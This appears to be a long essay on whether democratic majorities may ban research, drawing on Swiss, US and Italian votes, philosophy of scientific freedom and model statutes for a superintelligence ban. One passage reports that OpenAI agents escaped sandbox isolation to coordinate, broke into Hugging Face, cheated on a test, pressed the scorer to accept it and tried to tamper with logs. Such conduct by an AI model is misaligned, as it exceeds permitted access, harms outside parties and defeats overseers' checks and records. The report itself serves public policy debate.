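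The United States has no national referendum, but citizens in about half the states can propose laws. Depending on the state, these can be statutes or constitutional amendments, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot initiative*. Most of these states need only a simple majority to amend the constitution, although Florida requires 60%. A right in a state constitution therefore protects researchers well from the legislature but not very well from voters. These procedures also seem popular. *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026) reports that voters in Missouri and Montana added a right to direct democracy to their constitutions in November 2026.

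State voters remain bound by the federal Constitution. In 1964 the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado plan for electoral districts even though a majority in every county had approved it. If the First Amendment protects AI research, a state referendum can't take that protection away.

### Swiss votes on research bans

The Swiss have voted on research more often than anyone else. The 1998 gene protection initiative would have banned making, acquiring or passing on genetically modified animals, releasing modified organisms into the environment, and patenting modified animals and plants. It would also have required laws on risky research with modified organisms (Swiss Federal Assembly, *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «zum Schutz von Leben und Umwelt vor Genmanipulation»*, 1997). Applicants would have had to prove that their work was useful and safe and had no alternative, and explain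 why it was ethically acceptable.

The ban on modified animals would have directly affected medical research, since laboratories use altered mice to study diseases such as cancer. *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (Menzi, 2010) describes the fight over the initiative as a campaign of superlatives. In the vote on 7 June 1998, the initiative lost in every canton and by 1,252,302 votes to 624,964 overall (Swiss Federal Council, *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 7. Juni 1998*, 1998).

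Florianne Koechlin, an ecologist who helped lead the campaign, told BioWorld that it had lost mainly because medical issues dominated the debate. She was still convinced that most Swiss people didn't want genetic engineering in agriculture. A vote seven years later supported her view.

Before that, in 2004, voters decided whether scientists could take stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment. Parliament had passed a law allowing this, and opponents gathered signatures for a referendum. They complained that the law would undo a barely two-year-old ban on embryo research. Supporters replied that the embryos had no chance of survival anyway and that the research might lead to new treatments, according to Swissvotes, a database at the University of Bern.

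On 28 November voters accepted the law by 1,156,706 to 585,530 (Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 28. November 2004* (2005)). Because it was a statute, it didn't need a majority of cantons, though every canton approved it. The law allowed scientists to derive stem cells in Switzerland, while scientists in Germany could only import old ones.

The most sweeping proposal, put to a vote on 13 February 2022, would have banned all experiments on animals and humans, as well as imports of products developed using such experiments. It would also have required at least as much public money for alternative methods as for animal research. The Swiss federal government warned in its summary for voters, *Popular initiative “Yes to the ban on animal and human experiments”*, that Switzerland could no longer use animal experiments to develop new medicines,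 including vaccines, and that research might move abroad. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022) shows that the initiative lost by 1,895,061 votes to 499,485, again in every canton.

The government and the parties all opposed the 2022 initiative, and Swissvotes reports that coverage was negative in every news outlet surveyed. Scientists got more attention than the initiative's committee, and often spoke as people whose work was at stake. Swiss voters had already rejected bans or strict limits on animal experiments in 1985, 1992 and 1993. The closest result was in 1992, when 43.6% supported an initiative to reduce the experiments drastically, step by step. The 2022 ban, a stricter demand, got 20.9%.

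In Basel-Stadt, the canton where Roche and Novartis have their headquarters, support for the initiatives was close to the national average both times, at 33% in 1998 and 20% in 2022. This is some evidence against the idea that the Swiss were protecting their drug industry, but it doesn't rule it out, because Basel is also a left-leaning city where such initiatives might otherwise have done better.

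Voters have also approved general rules for research. In 2010, 77% accepted a constitutional article on research involving human beings. It requires the federal government to protect people's dignity and privacy where necessary, and to preserve freedom of research while doing so.

### The Swiss moratorium on modified crops

After their defeat in 1998, opponents of genetic engineering drafted a narrower initiative that did not restrict medicine. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2005) contains its text. The initiative kept Swiss agriculture free of genetic engineering for five years, during which nobody could import or sell genetically modified seeds and plants for growing, or modified animals for food production.

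The government and business associations opposed it, and opponents warned that even a temporary ban would damage Switzerland as a place for research (Swissvotes). Voters approved it anyway on 27 November 2005, by 1,125,835 votes to 896,482, with a majority in every canton (Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2006)).

The moratorium stops Swiss farmers from using the technology but doesn't cover research. Laboratory and greenhouse work remains legal, as do field trials with a permit, according to the Swiss National Council committee report *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). Research still faces practical obstacles. In 2008 masked activists destroyed part of a wheat trial near Zurich, and a company has little reason to test a plant that it can't sell.

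The Swiss moratorium was originally set for five years, but extensions have lengthened it to 25. In March 2010 parliament extended it to November 2013 by amending an ordinary statute, according to the Swiss federal government. Further extensions moved the end to 2017, 2021 and 2025. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the federal biosafety committee (SECB), reports that in June 2025 parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2030. The parliamentary committee had proposed only two more years and had cited that short period in arguing that the extension was constitutional.

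No extension of the moratorium has gone to a popular vote, although 50,000 citizens could have demanded a vote. A national research programme on modified plants reported in 2012 that it had found no specific danger to health or the environment, but parliament kept the moratorium. Laboratories therefore have reason to be wary of any promise that a ban on superintelligence will be temporary. If the law sets an end date but no test for lifting the ban, politicians may find it easiest to postpone the date.

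Opponents of genetic engineering have since tried to bring another food initiative to a vote, but the authorities found too few valid signatures. In 2026 the organisers filed a criminal complaint asking prosecutors to investigate what had happened to the missing signatures (Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*).

### Votes that protected research in the United States

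American voters have used referendums to protect research from politicians. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Patients' groups and scientists in California responded with Proposition 71, which 59% of voters approved on 2 November 2004. It established a state constitutional right to conduct stem cell research, founded an institute to fund the work and authorised $3 billion in bonds (Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2004)*). The measure barred the institute from funding the cloning of human beings.

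Missouri's Amendment 2 was more defensive. Members of the state legislature had repeatedly tried to criminalise a cloning technique that scientists hoped to use to make stem cells. On 7 November 2006 voters amended the state constitution to allow any stem cell research that federal law permits, and to stop state and local authorities from obstructing it. The amendment also banned attempts to clone a human being. Opponents called the ban misleading because the text defined cloning as implanting a cloned embryo in a womb, which allowed scientists to create one for research.

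The amendment passed with 51.2% of the vote, a margin of about 51,000 votes. Its supporters had spent around $30 million, nearly all of it from James and Virginia Stowers, the founders of a medical research institute in Kansas City. The result might have been different without so much money from people with a strong interest in the research.

It also matters whether voters have to pay. In 2007 New Jersey voters rejected a plan to borrow $450 million for stem cell research. In 2008 Michigan voters approved an amendment that permitted embryo research without committing the state to fund it. California's measure both established a right to do research and funded it, so its 59% vote doesn't show how many people cared about the right.

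### Italy's missing quorum

Italy's referendum of 12 and 13 June 2005 on repealing its embryo research ban failed because fewer than half of the electorate voted. Italian voters can repeal a statute by referendum but can't write a new one. The Constitutional Court had already refused to let them vote on repealing the entire law on assisted reproduction, because it thought the constitution required some protection for embryos.

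About 88% of those who voted on the research question wanted to lift the restrictions. But leading Catholic bishops had urged people to stay at home. This was sensible advice for anyone who wanted to keep the law, because a "no" vote would have helped the other side reach the quorum.

A quorum like Italy's would have invalidated all four Swiss votes, since turnout was between 37% and 44%. A consent condition that required support from half of all eligible voters would be even harder to meet. Swiss voters approved stem cell research by almost two to one, but those who voted for it made up only 24% of the electorate.

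### How far the results can be generalised

These votes suggest that people are reluctant to ban research they associate with medicine, and that they distinguish between investigating a technology and using it commercially. Swiss voters protected genetic research in 1998, and in 2005 they stopped farmers from growing genetically modified crops but let scientists continue their research.

But Swiss voters have rejected about nine in ten popular initiatives since 1891, on all kinds of subjects, so they might have turned down the bans of 1998 and 2022 out of general caution. Caution can't explain the results in California and Missouri, where the cautious choice would have been to leave the constitution alone. In those states, though, supporters of research chose the question and paid for most of the advertising, which may also explain the results.

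These votes are also too few and too unusual to prove a general rule, since they come from three countries and mostly concern embryos, animals and genes. Campaigners decide which questions reach the ballot, and they often combine several demands, so a voter who disliked only the 2022 import ban had to reject the whole initiative. Few of these voters had to consider a danger that might spread worldwide, and those who did, in 1998, heard mostly about medicine. A vote on superintelligence might likewise depend on whether the campaign focused on curing diseases or on losing control of machines.

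### Ballot measures on AI

Nobody seems to have put the building of superintelligence to a popular vote. The nearest attempts were in California. In December 2025, Ballotpedia (2025) counted five initiatives there to regulate AI and its developers and said they could be the first in the nation to reach voters. One, from Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, would have barred minors from using certain chatbots but would not have restricted research.

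Another proposal, closer to the subject, would have created an independent state commission on AI safety with regulatory powers, funded by fees and penalties on AI companies. Its proponent, Alexander Oldham, needed 546,651 signatures by 3 August 2026, according to the California Secretary of State. The measure did not reach the November ballot (Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*).

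Even this initiative wouldn't have given the public a continuing veto, because Californians would have voted once and the commission would then have made the decisions. Some AI questions did reach American ballots that November, and *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) lists their outcomes among the ways the elections matter for AI policy.

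## Should a democratic majority have authority over research?

A constitutional majority can usually remove a right to research, but that doesn't show that voters should have final authority over it. Philosophers have mainly defended scientific freedom by arguing that free inquiry finds truth more reliably, that inquiry is part of personal autonomy, and that a democracy needs knowledge its government doesn't control. These arguments are harder to apply when the research itself endangers people who never agreed to it.

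An imaginary experiment helps to test them. A privately funded laboratory wants to alter a relative of the smallpox virus to learn whether existing vaccines would still work. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that the virus escapes and causes a pandemic that kills ten million people, most of them abroad, and a one in 1,000 chance that the experiment leads to a vaccine that saves a million people. On average, the experiment would cause 100 deaths and save 1,000 lives. Most voters in the laboratory's country want to forbid it anyway.

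### Does free inquiry find more truth?

The argument from truth has four steps:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which scientific ideas will turn out to be right.
2. A scientific community therefore does best if its members try many approaches.
3. Scientists try more approaches when they can choose their own.
4. The resulting knowledge is valuable, so society should leave them free to choose.

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each person works alone on a share of the pieces, few of them will fit together. They do much better working in sight of each other, so that everyone can respond when somebody places a piece. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the group to what one person can see. Scientists coordinate in a similar way by reading each other's published results, and Polanyi thought central direction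 would bring science almost to a standstill.

Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer science towards useful results. In January 1945, on a BBC programme, neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. The story supports Polanyi's point that uses are unpredictable, but it also shows that harms can be as hard to foresee as benefits.

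The third step is open to doubt, because people can also divide up work by agreement. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher describes how his family of four looked for their lost dog. Searching the most likely route together would have been a mistake, so they discussed the problem and gave each person a role. A funding agency can likewise pay for several approaches. Polanyi would reply that the agency knows too little to divide the work well, and Kitcher admits that nobody can yet say how best to divide the work of science as a whole.

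Wilholt (2012) accepts that the argument supports freedom for individual researchers and groups, but not that it requires science as a whole to be free from outside interference. The argument is also stronger for the freedom to choose methods than for the freedom to choose questions, since industrial scientists have often been innovative while working on topics that someone else chose. And a community has no reason to value researchers' freedom more than the knowledge that freedom produces.

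On the figures given, the argument from truth still favours the virus experiment, because the expected benefit is ten times the expected harm. But if the chance of a pandemic were one in 5,000, the experiment would kill 2,000 people on average, and the argument would count against it. Nobody has good data on such rare events. People also can't learn from their errors unless they survive them. Wilholt quotes the jurist Nicolas Gundling, who compared seekers of truth to climbers who could never reach the summit if others drove away everyone who slipped. The comparison doesn't suit the virus experiment, because an accident would mainly hurt people who weren't doing the research.

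Polanyi's version helps private companies less than they might expect. He expressly excluded research in industrial and government laboratories. The scientists he describes coordinate through published results, so they cannot adjust their work to findings that a company keeps secret.

### Is research part of personal autonomy?

People need knowledge to think about their goals and pursue them effectively. A free person may therefore seek it, and others shouldn't interfere. The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte concluded that there is a human right to investigate every possible object of thought without limit. This right doesn't depend on results, so an amateur who never discovers anything has it too.

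Wilholt finds the argument weak in present-day debates. Autonomy must be weighed against other values, such as happiness and justice. Modern science is also largely a joint enterprise that the public pays for, and it can produce useful knowledge even if scientists don't choose what they study. Public roads increase everyone's freedom of movement, he points out, but nobody demands freedom of road building. The point about public money doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own research. But a company isn't a person seeking knowledge in order to live freely, so the argument supports its employees' freedom to inquire more than it supports the company's projects.

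The people the virus might kill also have autonomy. Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, quotes John Stuart Mill's view that freedom means pursuing our own good in our own way, provided we don't deprive others of theirs. A scientist who tries an experimental vaccine on herself can appeal to this view, but one who endangers strangers needs a further argument.

The best autonomy argument for allowing risky virus research is probably that everyone imposes small risks on others, for example by driving, and a rule against all such risks would leave nobody free. But drivers impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits of driving, while people in a distant country would bear the laboratory's risk without imposing a similar one in return. The autonomy argument is therefore much stronger for reading and thinking about viruses than for altering them.

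### Knowledge that the government does not control

Voters can choose policies that serve their interests only if they know what those policies are likely to do, and much of that knowledge comes from science. Governments therefore have an incentive to influence what scientists find. A government that succeeded would be manipulating the elections that give it authority, so science should be independent of government, much as courts are.

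In 1792 the mathematician Condorcet proposed that no public authority in revolutionary France should be able to suppress new truths that conflicted with its policies. Hilligardt and Wilholt, in *Science and Democracy*, trace this idea forward to the German liberals who put freedom of science into the constitution they drafted after the revolution of 1848. That constitution never took effect, but its list of rights influenced later ones. Julius Fröbel, one of these liberals, wanted "the rule of majorities in the realm of ends" and freedom in the realm of theory. On this view, a majority can decide which risks to accept, but it has no authority over factual questions such as how a virus spreads.

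The political argument is mainly against attempts to steer science towards particular results or suppress unwelcome ones. Companies can do this as well as governments, and Hilligardt and Wilholt also warn about other powerful actors. They think the argument also strengthens the case for making results public, since citizens can't use findings they never see. An AI company that dominates its field and publishes little might therefore threaten this kind of freedom as well as claim it.

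A government that stops the virus experiment for fear of an escape isn't favouring any scientific result, so the political argument doesn't count against the decision unless safety is a pretext. But the argument would count heavily against a ban on studying laboratory accidents, because voters need such studies to judge the danger. Likewise, a majority that banned research into a technology's safety would block evidence that might change its mind.

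According to Hartl, in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Polanyi believed that any state control of science would lead to the collapse of freedom throughout society. That is plausible for a state that tells all scientists what to do, as the Soviet Union tried to, but much less plausible for a narrow ban. Germany has restricted embryo research since 1990 without losing its other freedoms.

Wilholt (2010) concludes in *Scientific freedom* that the arguments from truth and from democracy both have to be weighed against other interests in each case. An appeal to scientific freedom should therefore begin a public debate rather than end it. This seems right, but it doesn't settle who should decide if the debate ends in disagreement.

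### Individual rights and collective decisions

The answer may depend on what a right is for. In *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, Brown contrasts two views of a right to research. The more common, liberal view treats it as protection from interference by the government and society. The republican view, which comes from a tradition that emphasises citizenship, treats it as a claim to belong to the political community.

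Brown prefers the republican view. Citizens of a democracy must be able to ask questions, gather information and criticise what they are told, so everyone should have a general right to inquiry. But scientific research is only one form of inquiry, and the general right doesn't cover every project. A right may protect scientists from interference, but it doesn't show that a particular project is worth doing. Brown thinks scientists can strengthen their claim by taking part in public debate about which research deserves support.

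Daniel Sarewitz raised a similar objection to California's constitutional right to stem cell research before voters approved it in 2004. In *Stepping Out of Line in Stem Cell Research*, published in the Los Angeles Times, he complained that the measure turned the privilege of doing research with public money into an absolute legal protection. The measure offered no equivalent protection to people who volunteered as research subjects.

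A weakness of the republican view is that if the community decides which research is valuable enough to protect, unpopular scientists may lose the right just when they need it. Brown's general right to inquiry would still let them argue, but perhaps not experiment. His case is also stronger for funding decisions than for bans, since showing that the privately funded virus experiment doesn't deserve support isn't enough to justify stopping it. Its danger to other people could justify a ban, but a defender of the liberal view can accept that reason too.

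Weinstein (2009), in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*, instead suggests that US courts should ask whether a restriction really affects fundamental individual rights or mainly concerns the general welfare. He argues that in a democracy, elected branches and the officials they authorise should decide questions of general welfare. Weighing a possible vaccine against a possible pandemic looks like such a question, so Weinstein's approach would probably leave the virus experiment to the legislature.

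Publishing can be a harder case. In 2005 the US government asked a journal to withhold a paper on how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The journal delayed publication, then went ahead because the critical information was already online. Weinstein notes that the authors were partly criticising the industry's poor security, so the paper contributed to democratic debate even though it might also have helped a criminal.

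The problem with this test is that a court can describe almost any right as a question of welfare. For example, it could treat a ban on unpopular political meetings as traffic policy. Weinstein also mentions that the law professor Eugene Volokh would protect the search for scientific truth as strongly as political speech. Where a constitution expressly guarantees freedom of research, as Germany's does, its drafters have already treated research as an individual right.

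### Kitcher's limits on free inquiry

In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of the same book, Kitcher describes people he calls the "scientific faithful". They agree that an experiment mustn't violate its subjects' rights, but they don't think moral or political concerns should limit which questions scientists ask. They think society can decide later what to do with the answers.

Kitcher tests this view with a deliberately silly example in which research could reveal how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish so that they exploded with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Since any use of the recipe would be terrible, even the faithful might agree that nobody should look for it. But they would add that such cases are extremely rare, because scientists can hardly ever predict how people will use a discovery.

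Kitcher's main argument, as Eigi explains it, is about research into supposed natural differences between races or sexes. He reads Mill as defending free speech as a way to protect a more basic freedom, the freedom to live as one chooses. In an unequal society, a study suggesting that a disadvantaged group is less able revives old prejudices, and refuting the study does little to remove them. People also tend to overrate evidence for such conclusions and underrate evidence against them. The research is therefore likely to make it harder for members of the group to live as they choose, so Kitcher concludes that scientists sometimes have good reason not to do it.

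But Kitcher opposes a legal ban, because the public would see it as political censorship and might become more prejudiced. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin object that even voluntary restraint could backfire, since conscientious scientists would leave the field to people who believe in natural inferiority. Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody would take up the abandoned work, and in others conscientious researchers could still expose its errors. Eigi prefers to rely on criticism from scientists with different viewpoints, who can refuse to accept a claim as knowledge if its supporters ignore objections.

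These alternatives to a ban are less useful against the virus. Criticism can't undo a virus's escape the way it can correct a false theory. Outlawing the experiment wouldn't reinforce a prejudice about a disadvantaged group, so Kitcher's reason for opposing a ban doesn't apply. If voluntary restraint would leave the field to reckless researchers, that is an argument for a law that binds everyone.

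Kitcher, however, wouldn't simply let a majority decide. In what he calls "well-ordered science", researchers pursue the questions that well-informed people would choose together after hearing each other's views. Hilligardt and Wilholt explain that he suggests approaching this ideal through groups of citizens who receive instruction and see how research works from the inside. Such groups resemble the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, more than an opinion poll. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of Kitcher's book for Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jamieson notes that Kitcher says little about the moral limits such people should set. His theory is therefore more useful for deciding which research to fund than which to ban.

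### Why bans on research often work badly

Even a majority with the right to ban research may have trouble writing a good law. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, legislators in at least 26 US states introduced bills against human cloning, which they defined in at least 14 different ways. One definition, used in bills in five states, did not cover the technique used for Dolly but seemed to cover identical twins.

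Laws can also outlast the science behind them. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose. Researchers soon found that many ordinary chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress didn't relax the rule until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues.

A ban may simply move research to another country. That would be especially unhelpful with the virus, because a pandemic could start in a less careful laboratory abroad and spread back. An international ban is also hard to achieve. Governments at the United Nations broadly agreed that nobody should clone babies, but they couldn't settle on a binding treaty because they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A ban may also stop researchers from discovering a defence against the danger, such as the vaccine in the example.

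These problems are a reason to prefer milder measures, such as professional codes or withholding dangerous details from publication, where those would work. They don't rule out a narrow ban on research with severe and unavoidable risks. Nor do they show that scientists should decide instead of voters, since a committee of scientists could also draft a bad rule. They are a particular concern for a public-consent condition, however, because voters can keep or lift a ban but can't easily correct a faulty definition.

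### When may scientists ignore the public?

In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder considers scientists who invite members of the public to make value judgments within a study and then dislike those judgments. For instance, citizens might want researchers to question Black patients' reports of pain but accept white patients' reports. Schroeder thinks the scientists must refuse to do this.

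He doesn't think strong disagreement is a good enough reason to overrule the public, because giving people authority means little if you overrule them whenever you disagree. A grave moral mistake by the public isn't enough either, because scientists would disagree about which mistakes were grave, and their own values would end up shaping the research. He argues instead that democracy gets its authority from the equality of citizens, so a majority that denies this equality undermines its own claim to be obeyed. But if the public cares little about animal welfare, scientists committed to democratic research must accept that judgment, even if it is seriously wrong.

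Schroeder writes about choices within studies, such as how much evidence to require, not about bans. If his principle also applied to bans, a majority could forbid the virus experiment out of exaggerated fear, though it could not forbid research on a disease out of contempt for the minority it mostly affects. This would give researchers much less protection than the German constitution does.

A defender of scientific freedom could try to extend the exception by arguing that if voters need independent knowledge to govern themselves, a majority that suppresses such knowledge also undermines its own authority. This argument would protect a study of whether a government's vaccines work, but it probably wouldn't protect the virus experiment, which the majority opposes because of the danger.

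Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* (2023) objects that scientists are often no better than the public at recognising which values fit democracy, and that the public has probably been better at it more often. Its author thinks Schroeder's argument better supports supervision by political or legal experts. Constitutional courts already provide some of this supervision, although judges can also get science wrong.

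### People without a vote

Most of the people the virus could kill live abroad and can't vote on the experiment. If majorities get their authority from equality, it is hard to see how 60% of one country's voters could accept the risk on behalf of everyone else. Refusing is easier to justify because it exposes foreigners to no new danger, though it may deprive them of a vaccine. A national majority therefore seems to have a stronger claim to stop the experiment than to authorise it.

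Voters would also need to know whether the one-in-100,000 estimate was reliable. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes an adversarial "science court" to help the public examine scientists' claims, according to King's College London's description of her book *Politics and Expertise*. Such a court could make the laboratory defend its estimate against opposing experts before the vote. Pamuk also suggests restricting research into dangerous new technologies.

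Now suppose that the laboratory can answer its question using fragments of virus that can't reproduce. Other people's safety is then no longer a reason to limit scientific freedom. If most voters still wanted to forbid the work because they disliked the idea of altering viruses, they would be claiming authority over the question itself. Polanyi and Fröbel would reject that claim. Schroeder's principle, if it applied to bans, might allow it, since disliking altered viruses doesn't deny anyone's equality.

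## Would a public-consent condition for superintelligence survive in court?

No court has ruled on a public-consent condition for AI, so any answer is a prediction based on rulings about reactors, crops, monkeys and parades. Much depends on how the legislature writes the condition. Four model statutes cover the main possibilities:

- Statute A bans training above a set amount of computing power until an expert body finds it safe.
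- Statute B contains the same ban, but only a vote of parliament can lift it.
- Statute C ends the ban once 60% of the public supports ending it, in a referendum or in three official surveys in a row.
- Statute D makes developers get a licence for each project, which the authority may refuse because the public doesn't accept the project.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence with no end date. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules for reviewing models. The pause works somewhat like statute A and the ban like statute B.

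An earlier draft by Sanders (2026), the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is even closer to statute B. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment, and expressly ended the moratorium. The draft quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings.

### The evidence of danger

If a German court accepts that large training runs are research, a government defending any of the four statutes has to point to a constitutional value such as the protection of life. In 2026 it could offer better evidence of danger than in 2025.

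The most concrete evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, although they were in separate sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate programs from each other. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

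This establishes that AI agents can coordinate against their instructions and attack outside computers, which gives a court some facts to start from, as the spread of pollen did in the German crop case. But the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting to seize power. A developer would also argue that better isolation could prevent it from happening again. The government could reply that the agents were already supposed to be isolated.

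The other important evidence is a warning from Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He began a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) covers the same event, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

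A week later, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

These numbers are an expert's judgment, which a court can't check the way it can check a log file. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks might take six to 12 months. An opposing company could cite this as evidence that a short pause would be enough, but that would stretch his argument. Patel (2026) explains in *Paul Christiano* that better security is meant to let developers slow down later without China stealing their work and racing ahead, so the pause alone wouldn't remove the danger.

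Sceptics argue that there is little to ban. Newport, a computer scientist, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. If he is right, a limit on computing power would prevent useful models without protecting anyone from superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, takes the more moderate view that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative".

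It is fair to call human extinction "speculative", but no longer fair to say the same of AI agents breaking into other people's computers. In December 2025, ITIF called existing systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". Seven months later, OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had asked for.

German courts applying the precautionary principle would probably accept this evidence as a basis for some restriction, but an American court applying strict scrutiny might not. The evidence does not show why public approval should decide when a ban ends.

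### Statute A: a ban until experts find training safe

Protecting life is clearly a legitimate aim. It is less clear that the ban would pass the second step of the proportionality test, which requires it to help achieve that aim, because other countries could go on training models. ITIF argues that China won't stop just because the United States does. Even supporters of a worldwide halt admit that acting alone achieves little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A German ban would probably gain less time, since the leading developers are elsewhere.

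A court would probably still accept that the ban helps, because a measure doesn't have to solve the whole problem. In its 2021 climate ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany couldn't escape its responsibility by pointing to emissions in other countries. But a small gain counts for less in the last step, when the court weighs it against the loss to research. The statute would therefore be much easier to defend as part of an international agreement.

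At the third step, a developer would propose milder rules, such as audits and stricter isolation of models during testing. The government could answer that these rules apply only once the dangerous model exists. That answer is reasonable for a model that might escape during its first tests, but not for the much smaller models that a low threshold would also cover.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They justify the low limit by arguing that better algorithms will get more ability out of the same computing power, and that nobody knows where the danger begins. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so it would have been illegal under this limit. A German court would allow parliament a safety margin, but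 it would ask why training another model like one already in wide use should be a crime.

The last step depends heavily on what "safe" means. If an expert body demanded certainty, the condition would become a permanent ban, a danger the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) also saw in the crop case. Requiring "broad scientific consensus", as the Statement on Superintelligence does, could have the same effect if a few dissenters could block that consensus.

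The statute should therefore say who sits on the body, what evidence it needs and how many members must agree. It should also require the body to give reasons that a court can review. If the body must also approve every project that meets the standard, the ban works as an entitlement licence and would probably survive in court.

### Statute B: a ban that only parliament can lift

A clause reserving repeal to parliament differs from statute A because nobody else can give permission. A laboratory that solved the safety problem would have to persuade politicians to change the law instead of submitting its evidence to an authority that was obliged to decide. The clause gives parliament no new power, since parliament can already repeal any statute, and it would not bind a later parliament. Under the Sanders data centre draft, for instance, a future Congress could repeal the moratorium without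 passing any of the laws that the draft requires first.

The developer's best argument is that statute A is milder and protects life equally well. The government would have to show that experts can't answer the whole question. They may be able to estimate that a system has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping human control, but they can't determine scientifically whether society should accept that chance. In the Kalkar reactor case, the Federal Constitutional Court left such decisions to parliament. This limit on expertise is probably the best legal argument for public consent in any form.

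Public controversy could also help the government. In the crop case, the court said that the legislature needed broad discretion "precisely against the background of a broad social and scientific debate". A parliament facing a divided public may therefore have more discretion, though it still needs a constitutional reason for its choice.

The Kalkar precedent applies only partly to Statute B, because the reactor's operator could get a licence by meeting a legal standard, while Statute B offers no licence. The statute could survive while the danger was serious and nobody knew how to test for it. It would become hard to defend once a reliable test existed, because requiring the test would then be the mildest effective rule.

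### Statute C: a ban that ends when enough people agree

Whether statute C is proportionate depends on whether consent is the aim of the law or only a procedure for deciding something else. The Statement's organisers sometimes treat it as an aim. Hardin writes in their press release that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent", as if proceeding without it were itself wrong.

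Suppose parliament adopts that view and declares that the law aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence against the public's wishes. The second and third steps of the test then become almost meaningless. A consent requirement achieves this aim perfectly, and no milder rule could, because the aim and the means are the same. A legislature could justify a popular veto over any research this way, so a court would have to object at the first step and ask whether consent is a good enough aim. In German law it probably isn't, since the constitutional principle of democracy gives no extra weight to a majority's mere preference.

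If the aim is safety and consent is only the procedure, statute C can keep the ban too long or end it too early. At 55% support the ban continues even if experts agree that training is safe, and at 62% it ends even if they are alarmed. Requiring scientific consensus as well, as the Statement does, would stop the ban from ending too early but not from lasting too long.

Surveys also introduce luck. Suppose that 61% of the public supports ending the ban and each survey questions 1,000 randomly chosen people. A single survey has about a 75% chance of finding at least 60% support, but three in a row have only about a 42% chance of all doing so. If true support stayed at 59%, quarterly surveys would still have a roughly 40% chance of ending the ban within ten years. It would be hard to justify imprisoning a researcher under a ban whose survival depends partly on who happened to be surveyed.

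A referendum avoids sampling error, but a binding national one would probably require amending the Basic Law. As an ordinary German statute, statute C is the least likely of the four to survive. Parliament could instead give the public influence without a veto by commissioning surveys or citizens' assemblies, publishing the results and then deciding for itself.

### Statute D: a licence that depends on public acceptance

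An authority that cited public opinion under statute D would be following the law, unlike the Bremen authority in the monkey case. But "public acceptance" is still not a definite rule for researchers, and the authority may refuse a safe project.

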